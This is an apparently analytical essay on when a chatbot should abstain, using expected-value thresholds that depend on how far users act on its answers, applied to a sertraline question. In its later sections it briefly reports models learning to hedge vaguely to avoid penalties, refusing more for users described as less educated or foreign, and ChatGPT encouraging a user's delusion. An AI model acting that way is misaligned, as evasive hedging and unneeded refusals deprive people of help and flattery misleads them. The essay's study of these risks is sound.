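The basic rule for abstaining comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which dealt with pattern recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. Suppose an error has a penalty of 1, a rejection has a penalty of *c*, and a correct answer has none. If the system's best guess is right with probability *q*, guessing has an average penalty of 1 − *q*. The system should therefore guess only when 1 − *q* is less than *c*, or equivalently when *q* is above 1 − *c*.

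With a rejection cost of 0.2, for example, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the system doesn't need to know whether it is 88% or 96% sure, since it would answer either way. The version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the rejection cost depend on the input, so each question can have its own threshold.

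Language models mostly learn under a different rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because most of the tests their developers care about give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. They propose adding a confidence target, *t*, to each question. The model would read that it should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score for answering is then:

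*q − (1 − q) × t ÷ (1 − t)*

This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75% (the 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 points at 90%.

The last penalty is the same as in the example of users A and B. But the 90% target is based on the assumption that both users act on everything the AI tells them, and neither does.

### Adding the user's acceptance

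Let *b* be the benefit of acting on a right answer and *h* the harm of acting on a wrong one. The user acts on a share *r* of right answers and a share *w* of wrong ones. If the AI is right with probability *q*, then:

*expected value of answering = q × r × b − (1 − q) × w × h*

Abstaining counts as zero for now. Answering is worthwhile when the expected value is positive, and rearranging gives the threshold:

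*q > wh ÷ (rb + wh)*

The threshold is 4.05 ÷ 4.95, or 81.8%, for A and 8.1 ÷ 9.05, or 89.5%, for B. An answer the AI is 85% sure of would gain A 0.16 points on average and lose B 0.41, so the AI should answer A but not B. If both users acted on every answer, *r* and *w* would equal 1 and the formula would give Chow's rule again, with a threshold of 90%.

The threshold depends on the ratio of *w* to *r*, so it stays the same if reliance raises both in the same proportion. Someone who acts on 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a threshold of 81.8%, the same as A, who acts on 90% and 45%. More is at stake for A in each answer, but the gains and losses are larger by the same proportion. Evidence that people follow an AI more when they feel close to it therefore doesn't justify a stricter threshold. Their acceptance of wrong answers would have to rise proportionally more than their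 acceptance of right ones.

Estimates from the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggest that, with the same benefit and harm, switching from the neutral chatbot to the warm one would raise the threshold from 80.8% to 84.9%, though these estimates are very imprecise.

Reliance can't push the threshold above *h*/(*b* + *h*), which is 90% here, unless people accept wrong answers more often than right ones. If the people in Shekar and colleagues' study had acted on every medical answer they judged valid, their threshold would have been 89.2% without any bond with the source, so a bond could not have raised it by a full percentage point.

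The harm from an error has no such limit, and changing it can move the threshold much further.

| User and question | Harm if wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| User A, medicine | 9 | 81.8% |
| User B, medicine | 9 | 89.5% |
| User B, medicine, slower to notice errors | 12 | 91.9% |
| User A, medicine, but ill and living alone | 18 | 90.0% |
| User A, choice of film | 1 | 33.3% |
| User B, choice of film | 1 | 48.6% |

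Doubling the harm moves A's threshold slightly more than replacing A with B does. The difference between a film and a medicine is larger still, and an AI can recognize it from the question without knowing anything about the user's feelings.

The value of abstaining also depends on where B turns instead, so it isn't zero. If B goes to a pharmacist whose advice is worth 0.3 points on average, the threshold rises to 92.8%. If B has nobody to ask and turns to a worse source that loses B 0.3 points on average, it falls to 86.2%. So isolation can raise the threshold by making mistakes more damaging and lower it by making abstaining less useful.

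Kalai and colleagues considered matching the penalty to the likely real-world harm but judged it impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the group of users. However, they were designing public tests and wanted thresholds that competing developers could agree on. A company can set thresholds for its own product without anyone else's agreement, but it would still have to estimate *r*, *w* and *h*.

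### Whether models can follow a threshold

A threshold is useful only if the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of Kalai and colleagues' work, tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test, under instructions that stated the credit for abstaining. The models abstained more often when the threshold was higher, but not nearly often enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by never answering.

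These models are about a year old, and SimpleQA's questions cover obscure facts, such as the years a 19th-century Mexican politician was vice president. In a simple check, the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. At a threshold of 50%, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30.

Training a model to follow different thresholds proved harder than giving it instructions. In an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, the model's error rate stayed about the same whatever the target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to a routine step in the training method. The model attempts the same question several times, and the method scores each attempt, subtracts the group's average, and divides by how spread out the scores are. Suppose the model abstains on three of four attempts, scoring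 0 each time, and answers wrongly on the fourth. The wrong answer then counts as −1.73 whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. The model therefore gets the same correction in both cases and can't learn that the 9-point error was worse.

He and colleagues removed the division. Because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, the largest penalties then began to dominate the training. To fix this, they gradually shrank the scores for high targets during training. They shrank the reward and the penalty by the same factor, which leaves the threshold unchanged, just as an equal rise in *r* and *w* does.

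With these changes, a single small model followed the targets in its instructions. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, abstention rose fairly smoothly as the target increased in steps of one percentage point. At low targets, the model mostly dropped wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones. A model like this could, in principle, apply a target of 82% to one user and 90% to another.

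But 81% accuracy is 9 points short of a 90% target, and the thresholds for A and B differ by less than 8 points, so B could end up with answers no more reliable than those meant for A. Across all the questions pooled together, a larger model fell short by an average of only 0.1 points, but on SimpleQA it fell short by an average of 37. The mathematics results may be a poor guide to performance on questions about drug interactions, which depend heavily on recalling facts.

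*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule, which assumes correct probabilities, no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of data, which worked better on remote-sensing images. A chatbot might similarly need a stricter threshold for medicines than for mathematics if the model is more overconfident about medicines.

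### Fitting advice to the person who receives it

Some methods already account for whether people will accept an answer. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a model with a simulated listener that accepted or rejected its answers. The training depended on both whether each answer was right and whether the listener accepted it. When people judged the trained model's answers to trivia questions, they accepted 47% fewer wrong ones and just as many right ones.

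If B's acceptance changed in the same way, *w* would fall from 0.90 to about 0.48, and B's threshold would fall from 89.5% to 81.9%, almost the same as A's. A model whose wording helps B spot its errors could then answer B about as often as it answers A. This calculation is optimistic because the trained model also abstained more, so some of the 47% reduction may come from wrong answers it no longer gave. The listener also had no attachment to the speaker. To simulate an attached listener, researchers would first have to study how attached people react to an AI's doubts.

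*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) describes a system that fits its advice to a particular expert, such as a doctor who makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The system estimates how likely the expert is to accept a recommendation that contradicts their own decision. It gives the recommendation only if this should improve the final decision enough to justify the time spent considering it. In one simulated case, the doctor was 90% accurate with male patients and 60% accurate with female patients, but almost equally confident about both. The system learned to offer this doctor more accurate and more confident advice than the alternatives did, and it corrected more decisions while interrupting less.

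The acceptance rate cancels out here too, if considering advice carries no penalty. The expected improvement is the chance of acceptance times the difference between following the advice and ignoring it, so the acceptance rate changes the size of the improvement but not whether it is positive or negative. If there is a penalty, people who accept advice more often should get more of it. Suppose a recommendation would improve the decision by 0.10 points if accepted, and considering it carries a penalty of 0.05. It is worth giving to someone who accepts 90% of such advice, for whom the expected improvement is 0.09, but not to someone who accepts 40%, for whom it is 0.04.

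This is the opposite of what B needs, because the system estimates acceptance from how confident the expert and the AI are, without separate rates for right and wrong advice. It can therefore represent a person who accepts a lot of advice, but not one who accepts errors too readily.

Wolczynski and colleagues' results all come from simulations based on data about heart disease, loans and staff turnover. To use the system with real people, they would first record each expert's decisions in a risk-free practice period. Chatbot users have no such period, and the company that runs the chatbot rarely learns what they did after reading an answer. It can't give them false medical advice to find out. It might instead look for signs that users check answers, such as opened links, but it wouldn't know if someone read the leaflet that came with their medicine.

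### Where to put the reliance signal

Developers could build reliance into the training reward by attaching an invented conversation history to each practice question and taking off more points for a wrong answer to a reliant user. With the numbers above, a right answer would always earn 1 point, and an error would lose 4.5 points for someone like A and about 8.5 for someone like B. The finished model would estimate reliance on its own from the conversation, which is convenient, but developers couldn't easily see which details it was using.

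A separate classifier would be easier to inspect. It would estimate the user's reliance from the conversation, and a fixed rule would turn the estimate into an instruction, such as a confidence target of 82% or 90%. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the target could go in the system message, the instructions a company gives a model before the user writes anything. A model like He and colleagues' could then serve both groups without retraining. Developers could test the classifier on its own, correct it or switch it off.

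An AI that uses the same confidence threshold for answering every user doesn't need to detect who relies on it. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a training method of this kind, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. This scoring favors answering whenever the AI is more than 50% confident, regardless of the user or question. That threshold is far too low for questions about medicines if errors do nine times as much harm as right answers do good.

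A stricter threshold would deprive people like A of some useful answers. If the AI withholds an answer it is 85% sure of, each A loses about 0.16 points and each B avoids losing about 0.41, so withholding it from everyone is better overall only if more than about 28% of users resemble B. If 8% do, the share of people in the UK survey who used AI for emotional purposes every week, the best single threshold is 82.9%, barely above A's. But if most people are as bad at spotting medical errors as Shekar's participants were, nearly everyone resembles B, and a strict threshold for medical questions would suit them.

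### Recognising a reliant user

A system that treats reliant users differently must first identify them. Asking them doesn't work well, because many people who are dependent on a chatbot don't describe themselves that way. The most detailed attempt to identify them from their conversations is a taxonomy that Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026. It lists 14 behaviours that may indicate problematic emotional reliance, including trusting the AI's personal advice, letting it settle emotional judgments and claiming that nobody else can meet one's needs. It separately lists 35 kinds of relational harm, meaning bad outcomes that arise from the relationship with the AI.

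The team applied the list to 114 conversation histories that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, after removing those that were only role-play. Three to five people coded each history message by message and kept the labels that a majority agreed on. At least one reliance behaviour appeared in 72 histories (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Five histories contained about 60% of those messages.

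Relational harm appeared in 12 histories (10.5%). The coders most often recorded negative emotions and dependency. One user, for example, was hurt that the AI had stopped sending poems and imaginary flowers. The study can't show that reliance caused these harms, and some users had turned to the AI because of a crisis, such as a partner's affair.

These percentages describe people who chose a companion app and were willing to donate their chats, so they can't be applied to everyone who uses ChatGPT. The most common behaviour, treating the AI as a genuine companion, appeared in 58 of the 72 histories and included asking it about its "experiences". This is weak evidence of whether someone would believe what it says about ibuprofen. Trusting its personal advice (22 histories) and deferring to its emotional judgments (13) are closer to accepting what it says. Even these concern relationships more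 than facts, and nobody checked whether the advice was right.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could find the same behaviours. They scored each set-up with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met their standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70 for finding the behaviour. The best scores were 0.91 for trust in the AI's advice and 0.93 for deference. For the other two behaviours, no set-up found the single case of returning compulsively to the AI or any of the five cases of feeling no need to talk to other people.

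The researchers tried many combinations of models and instructions on the same data and reported the best for each behaviour, which inflates the scores. Some high scores are also based on very few people. The detector for distress about the attachment scored 0.96, but all the examples came from two histories.

The test sets contained one real case for every four other messages, a much higher share than in the full histories. A detector that found 90% of the real cases in such a set, and was right in 90% of its alarms, would raise false alarms on 2.5% of the other messages. Trust in the AI's advice appeared in only 201 of the 12,726 user messages. At that frequency, the same detector would raise about 181 correct alarms and 313 false ones, so only 37% of its alarms would be right. The real figure might be higher, because the researchers deliberately made half of the comparison messages difficult.

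### When most alarms are false

A detector's flags are much less reliable when the group it is meant to detect is rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Suppose a detector flags 90% of these users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 who show these signs and 49,925 of the other 998,500, so only about 2.6% of its flags would be correct.

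| Who the detector looks for | Correct alarms per million users | False alarms per million users | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily attached users (0.15%) | 1,350 | 49,925 | 2.6% |
| The same, after two separate alarms | 1,215 | 2,496 | 33% |
| Weekly emotional users (8%) | 72,000 | 46,000 | 61% |

Waiting for a second alarm helps a lot if the detector's mistakes are independent, but they probably aren't, since someone who writes affectionately to everyone could set it off every time. Still, the possible benefit is a good reason to look for repeated patterns, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, instead of reacting to one message. If one alarm were enough, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.86% for half of its alarms to be right.

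The last row is more encouraging because ordinary emotional reliance is far more common than heavy attachment. But using AI for emotional purposes every week doesn't mean that someone accepts more wrong answers, so a detector could identify all of these weekly users and still miss people like B.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the AI responds to them. The 49,925 people flagged by mistake lose almost nothing if the AI only moves the advice to ring a pharmacist from the last line to the first, but they lose useful information if it refuses to answer. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that detection alone should never justify a drastic one. For a user who keeps deferring to the AI, they suggest asking for the user's own judgment first or offering several possibilities. That suits a question about a quarrel better than one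 about warfarin, where the user needs one clear instruction.

Detecting reliance also requires a system to read intimate conversations over long periods. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this can become surveillance, especially if a company keeps the results as a profile or uses them to increase engagement. A company that knows which users trust its AI most could use that knowledge to protect them or to sell them things.

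### What a model might learn by accident

A model trained to avoid errors can do so by becoming vague. If a worried user asks whether two medicines are safe together, the reply "Many people take these together, but everyone is different" is hard to mark as wrong, so it isn't penalized. The user may still read it as a yes and take the tablets. To prevent this, graders would have to judge what a typical user would do after reading the reply, much as the simulated listener in *LACIE* did.

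A heavy penalty can also teach a model to abstain too much. For example, the measure of missed targets that He and colleagues used improves whenever a model refuses questions it might get wrong, so they also reported a score that gives credit for right answers. In an emergency, abstaining can be worse than a cautious guess. Someone with chest pain who reads "I can't tell whether this is serious" may wait. An unnecessary trip to hospital wastes an evening, while wrongly telling them to stay at home could kill them, so a model should need far more confidence to tell them to stay at home than to send them to hospital. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out such differences between errors.

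Training might also teach the model to react to the wrong feature of the user. If most of the reliant users in its practice conversations are sad, hedging whenever anyone sounds sad will earn nearly the same reward as recognising reliance, and sadness is much easier to spot. Suppose 0.15% of users are heavily attached, and 80% of them and 10% of everyone else write something sad in a given week. Only about 1.2% of the sad users would be heavily attached. The rest would get vaguer answers because they'd had a bad week, and might learn to hide their feelings to get a clear answer about a medicine.

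In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' tests, a model refused more questions when the user's description mentioned little education and a foreign background, though nobody had deliberately trained it to. A model trained to take reliance into account could similarly learn to respond to sadness instead. Developers could reduce this risk by including cheerful reliant users and sad first-time users in the practice conversations. They could then ask the trained model the same questions with and without a sad remark, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with their warm models. If the remark alone makes it abstain more often, the model has learned to respond to sadness.

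## Should an AI's honesty depend on how much the user relies on it?

Even if a model could recognise reliant users perfectly, its developers would still have to decide whether it should answer them differently. Take someone who lives alone, writes to a chatbot most nights and has taken sertraline, an antidepressant, for two years. One Friday evening they tell it that they have felt well for months but the tablets make them tired, and they ask whether they can stop taking them.

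Suppose the chatbot is 99% sure that a user shouldn't stop taking their antidepressant all at once. Stopping suddenly can cause dizziness, anxiety and other withdrawal symptoms, so doctors normally lower the dose in steps. The chatbot is also 85% sure that this user is ready to start lowering the dose. If the chatbot is wrong, the depression may return while they are alone. Almost everyone would want the chatbot to warn any user against stopping suddenly, but it is harder to decide what it should do with its 85% judgment that this user is ready.

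### What advisers owe people who depend on them

The argument for treating reliant users differently is that human advisers already owe more to people who depend on them. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost about £17,000 after a bank vouched for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that advisers can be liable for careless advice if they took responsibility for it and the other person reasonably relied on it. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility".

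A chatbot maker's notice that AI can make mistakes might not protect it from liability, because courts don't always uphold disclaimers. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor valuing a modest house for a mortgage lender missed a dangerous chimney, and the buyer won damages despite a disclaimer. The judges thought the disclaimer unreasonable, partly because most such buyers relied on the valuation and many couldn't easily afford their own survey. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's maker owes its users a similar duty. If it does, a general notice would probably protect the maker less when the maker knows that many people act on the chatbot's answers without checking them.

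Doctors may also owe two patients different warnings about the same treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician hadn't told a woman with diabetes about a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, or that the doctor should know this particular patient would find significant.

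Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, which means they must put the client's interests before their own. That duty would conflict with the interests of a company that earns more when users keep chatting. English courts can also undo a transaction if one person agreed to it under the undue influence of someone they trusted, and the usual protection is independent advice. Since *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), a bank that accepts a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts has had to take steps to ensure she understands the risks, normally by getting a lawyer's confirmation. The judges required this for all non-commercial guarantees, so banks don't have to assess how much one person trusts the other.

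Consumer law takes vulnerability into account too. A 2005 EU directive gives extra protection to groups who are especially vulnerable to a sales practice because of their age, infirmity or credulity, if the trader could have foreseen this. The EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An honest mistake about sertraline probably wouldn't break that ban, and the Act doesn't list loneliness or attachment among these vulnerabilities. A company that used signs of loneliness to sell subscriptions would be closer to what the ban covers.

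These laws support extra care for dependent people, mainly through fuller warnings and outside advice. They don't support telling such people something less accurate for their own good.

### The case for treating users alike

A company that adjusted its model's answers to users' attachment would have to look for signs of it in what they write about their loneliness, marriages or grief. The EU AI Act's restrictions on emotion recognition don't prevent this, because they apply only to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices. The best reply to this privacy concern is that a company can learn a lot by checking its model's messages instead of the users'. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed over a million words of ChatGPT conversations with Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was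 in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him.

A company can check a chatbot's messages for flattery and false claims, which is less intrusive than rating users' attachment. But these checks can't identify which users need a stricter standard. The company could let people opt in to extra warnings, though many heavily reliant users don't think of themselves as reliant.

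Another objection is that a detector of emotional reliance would wrongly flag some users, who never asked for special treatment. One reply is that a uniform rule also suits some people badly, and a false alarm does little harm if it only reorders the answer. This reply is much weaker if the chatbot withholds an answer, or if the user notices being treated as fragile.

Withholding answers could do the most harm to people with nowhere else to turn. The person on sertraline may have no friend to ask and no appointment for three weeks, and might stop taking the tablets that night if the chatbot won't help. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published a constitution describing the values it wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution*, a set of outside notes on that document, quotes its principle that "unhelpfulness is never trivially safe".

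The chatbot can meet much of this objection by withholding only the uncertain judgment. It can still warn against stopping suddenly and suggest taking the usual dose until the person can reach a pharmacist. That works because staying on the same dose for a few more days is normally safe. The same advice wouldn't work for someone who thinks a new medicine is causing a severe reaction, because continuing might be more dangerous than stopping.

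The last objection is that it would be unfair to give two people different answers to the same question. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, told models to apply the same standards in similar situations, but also to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details (OpenAI, 2025). Kidney disease is clearly relevant to a question about a medicine. Reliance is relevant if it makes someone more likely to act on a wrong answer, as *Montgomery* would suggest, but experiments haven't established that it does. Until they do, this objection is hard to answer, especially if the chatbot gives people different information and not just the same information in a different order.

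OpenAI replaced those rules in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The same passage encourages the model to mention consequences the user may have overlooked. Recommending a pharmacist fits that approach because the user still makes the decision, but hiding an 85% estimate fits it less well because it leaves the user with less information to decide on.

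### Whether emphasis can mislead

A compromise would keep truthfulness and calibration the same for everyone. Depending on how much the user relies on it, the chatbot could still vary how sure it must be before giving a verdict, how prominently it states its doubts and how strongly it urges outside help. But people can still form a false belief from sentences that are all accurate.

Suppose a chatbot tells a careful reader and a trusting reader that they are each probably ready to lower their dose, and each reader then estimates how confident the chatbot is. Its actual confidence is 85%, and the readers' estimates below are invented.

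| | Careful reader's estimate | Trusting reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt in the last line | 85% | 97% |
| Doubt in the first line | 72% | 86% |

When the doubt comes last, the careful reader's estimate is exactly right and the trusting reader's is 12 points too high. When it comes first, the trusting reader's estimate is almost right and the careful reader's is 13 points too low. Neither order gives both readers an accurate impression, so using the same words for everyone isn't neutral. Changing the order for each reader would be honest if it brought their estimate closer to the correct figure of 85%, but manipulative if the aim was to make the trusting reader believe the odds were even because that seemed safer.

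In practice, the chatbot has no information about what either reader believes. To find out, developers could show both orders to reliant users and other users and ask how sure the chatbot seemed. If the two groups gave similar estimates, there would be no reason to word the answer differently for them.

OpenAI's 2025 rules listed "selective emphasis" among the ways a model might steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. They also treated deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as "lying by omission". Anthropic's constitution lets Claude choose what to emphasise out of compassion, but forbids creating false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. Anthropic says the document is meant to help with difficult trade-offs, including balancing honesty with compassion. An AI can state a doubt first under both sets of rules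 if the user still gets all the important facts.

Abstaining honestly is more difficult. If the chatbot is 85% sure that someone is ready and writes "I don't know whether you're ready", the statement is literally correct, but the user may think the chatbot has no idea. A more honest answer would be "I have a view, but I'm not sure enough to advise you on this." If the user then asks how sure it is, the chatbot should say 85%. A stricter threshold then only stops the chatbot from volunteering a verdict and doesn't hide its estimate.

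Users should also be able to find out that their history affects the answer. The 2025 rules barred models from quietly applying instructions that materially changed a response in a way that would mislead the user. According to Mowshowitz, under the current rules the model should use what it knows about a user "silently or naturally" where possible. That makes sense for remembering that someone is vegetarian. But someone who asks about sertraline and gets a more guarded answer because they write every night might reasonably want to know why. A company probably shouldn't make an adjustment that it would be embarrassed to tell the user about.

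### A stricter standard for everyone

A company could avoid these problems by being stricter with every user on subjects where mistakes are dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 rules partly did this. On medical, legal and financial questions, models were to inform people and add a short disclaimer, without giving definitive advice that should come from a licensed professional. If a user gets dizzy when standing up, for example, an acceptable answer explains the likely cause and when to see a doctor, while "You have orthostatic hypotension" is unacceptable.

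Another rule was that models should not recommend specific treatments or medication when discussing mental health. Under these rules, a model probably shouldn't have told someone asking about sertraline whether they were ready to stop taking it, however attached they were to the model. Companies building their own products on OpenAI's models could override the rule about professional advice.

An AI could withhold tentative verdicts from everyone on risky topics, much as the judges in *Etridge* made independent advice routine for a whole category of risky transactions. It wouldn't need to detect which users rely on it, and nobody would get a different answer because they are lonely. But people who would have checked a tentative verdict would lose it too. For medicines, that loss may be small, because many people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The same caution would be tiresome and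 pointless in a conversation about films.

Strictness also conflicts with what people like in a product. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* advertised a March 2026 update to ChatGPT as reducing "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". A trusting user would benefit from less overly declarative phrasing, but might not benefit from fewer caveats unless the model can tell which ones are unnecessary. If users dislike caveats, a company will probably find it easier to keep them if it uses them only for dangerous subjects.

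### Reducing the reliance itself

Developers could also try to make people less dependent on the chatbot. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which neither users nor other developers could override. Its models may not engage people in relationships that undermine their capacity or desire for human ones. If a user is lonely, the model can offer to talk, but shouldn't write that it wishes it could hold them. If a user wants to stop speaking to all their friends, the model should suggest telling the friends how the user feels.

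OpenAI also tests for emotional reliance, which it defines, according to Search Engine Journal, as signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. This definition is much narrower than regularly turning to a chatbot for comfort.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update that the company developed with more than 170 mental health experts. With the update, 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of OpenAI's standards for recognising distress, responding with care and guiding people towards real-world support. A model could meet these standards and still give a user false information about a medication such as sertraline.

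Other designers would change the features that make a chatbot seem to care. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, argue that chatbots spread "affective misinformation" when their manner suggests an understanding they lack. One of them tried ten prompts on each of six chatbots. Several features that made the chatbots seem human, such as revealing an answer gradually as if someone were typing, had no technical purpose. Bhat and Long want designs that make an AI's limits clear during the conversation, because they think disclosures and fine print rarely change people's intuitive ideas about AI. But they didn't study users, so their audit can't show whether such designs would make people less attached or better at catching mistakes.

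In earlier research, schoolchildren described ChatGPT as "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. Reminding people that they are talking to software may therefore tell them something they already know without changing how they feel.

Reducing reliance can hurt people too. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a new study in which some users grieved after an update changed their AI companion's personality. A sudden change could leave the person on sertraline with less comfort while they are considering stopping it. They would still need an answer that evening, and being less attached might not help them judge it. Reducing reliance makes most sense when the reliance is harming someone in other ways, such as by replacing their friends.

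Anthropic's constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, for instance when they want working code but don't want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about them having other support. By this standard, someone might endorse talking to Claude about their evenings but not letting it decide whether they take their medicine. Claude could comfort them in both conversations and still refer them to a pharmacist about the medicine.

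The standard of honesty in Claude's constitution doesn't depend on how attached the user is. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz quotes a passage that justifies honesty partly because it is a core part of human ethics and partly because of Claude's position and influence on society. The second reason favours using the same standard for everyone, because people can't judge an AI from each other's experiences if it is more truthful with some of them than with others.

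### The rules that apply now

OpenAI's current Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that care includes attending to people's circumstances and following professional norms. Together these fit the compromise fairly well, since the facts stay the same while the help can depend on the person. But the values are too general to settle whether a user's attachment should change an answer about sertraline.

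In August, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its AI rulebook. In the October version, it also tells the model not to give people the answers it thinks they want to hear, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. On the day OpenAI published that version, it made ChatGPT's language less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The main model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. That model may already have been less flattering, but the notes don't explain the difference.

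OpenAI also has separate rules for users aged 13 to 17. It tells its models to put these users' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals, and to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help. This is a precedent for changing how a model treats people because they may be more vulnerable. But age is easier to define and check than attachment, and people already expect adults to treat teenagers differently.

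AI models don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of these rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%, even when the developers' own models did the judging. Those models are over a year old, but OpenAI admits that its current ones don't fully follow the new Model Spec either. An extra rule about reliant users would be harder to follow than most, because the model would first have to recognise which users are reliant.

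Laws on companion chatbots mostly don't regulate accuracy. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could think it was human, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to remind users during long conversations that they aren't talking to a human. Neither law requires a companion to give accurate medical answers or to disclose uncertainty about them.

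In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that went further on reliance. They would require providers of humanlike AI to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene in extreme cases. The monitoring that the privacy objection is about would then be a legal duty. None of these rules would help the person on sertraline judge whether the answer they got was likely to be right.

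### Five answers to the question about sertraline

Each position leads to a different answer on the Friday evening.

| Position | Possible reply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer for everyone | "You're probably ready to come off it, but lower the dose gradually. Your doctor can help." | A trusting user may start cutting the dose alone |
| Lower stated confidence for reliant users | "I'm only about 60% sure you're ready to come off it." | It's untrue, since the chatbot is 85% sure |
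| Same facts, different emphasis for reliant users | "Please don't stop tonight. Keep to your usual dose and ring a pharmacist or your doctor about lowering it. I think you're probably ready, but I could be wrong." | The chatbot has to recognise who is reliant |
| Strict standard for everyone asking about medicines | "Please don't stop tonight. Keep to your usual dose and ring a pharmacist or your doctor. I'm not sure enough to advise you on whether you're ready." | Careful users don't get the 85% judgment unless they ask |
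| Less reliance | The ordinary answer, with encouragement over the following weeks to confide in other people | It does little about the decision that evening |

The third reply would be good for almost anyone. It starts with what the chatbot is most sure of, suggests something safe to do and states the chatbot's opinion openly. Users with no attachment to the chatbot would lose very little by reading it. If everyone got that reply, the company wouldn't need to detect reliance, and nobody could complain of getting a different answer. The strict reply would be better if people tended to act on "probably ready" and ignore the rest. Developers could test this with readers who face no real decision about a medicine.

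The chatbot would still have some reasons to give different answers. If the person had written in March that their depression came back the last time they stopped, the chatbot should mention it, because it affects whether they are ready to stop. It would matter just as much if they felt nothing for the chatbot. Because they write most nights, the chatbot could also ask on Monday whether they had rung the pharmacist, and correct its answer if the pharmacist disagreed.
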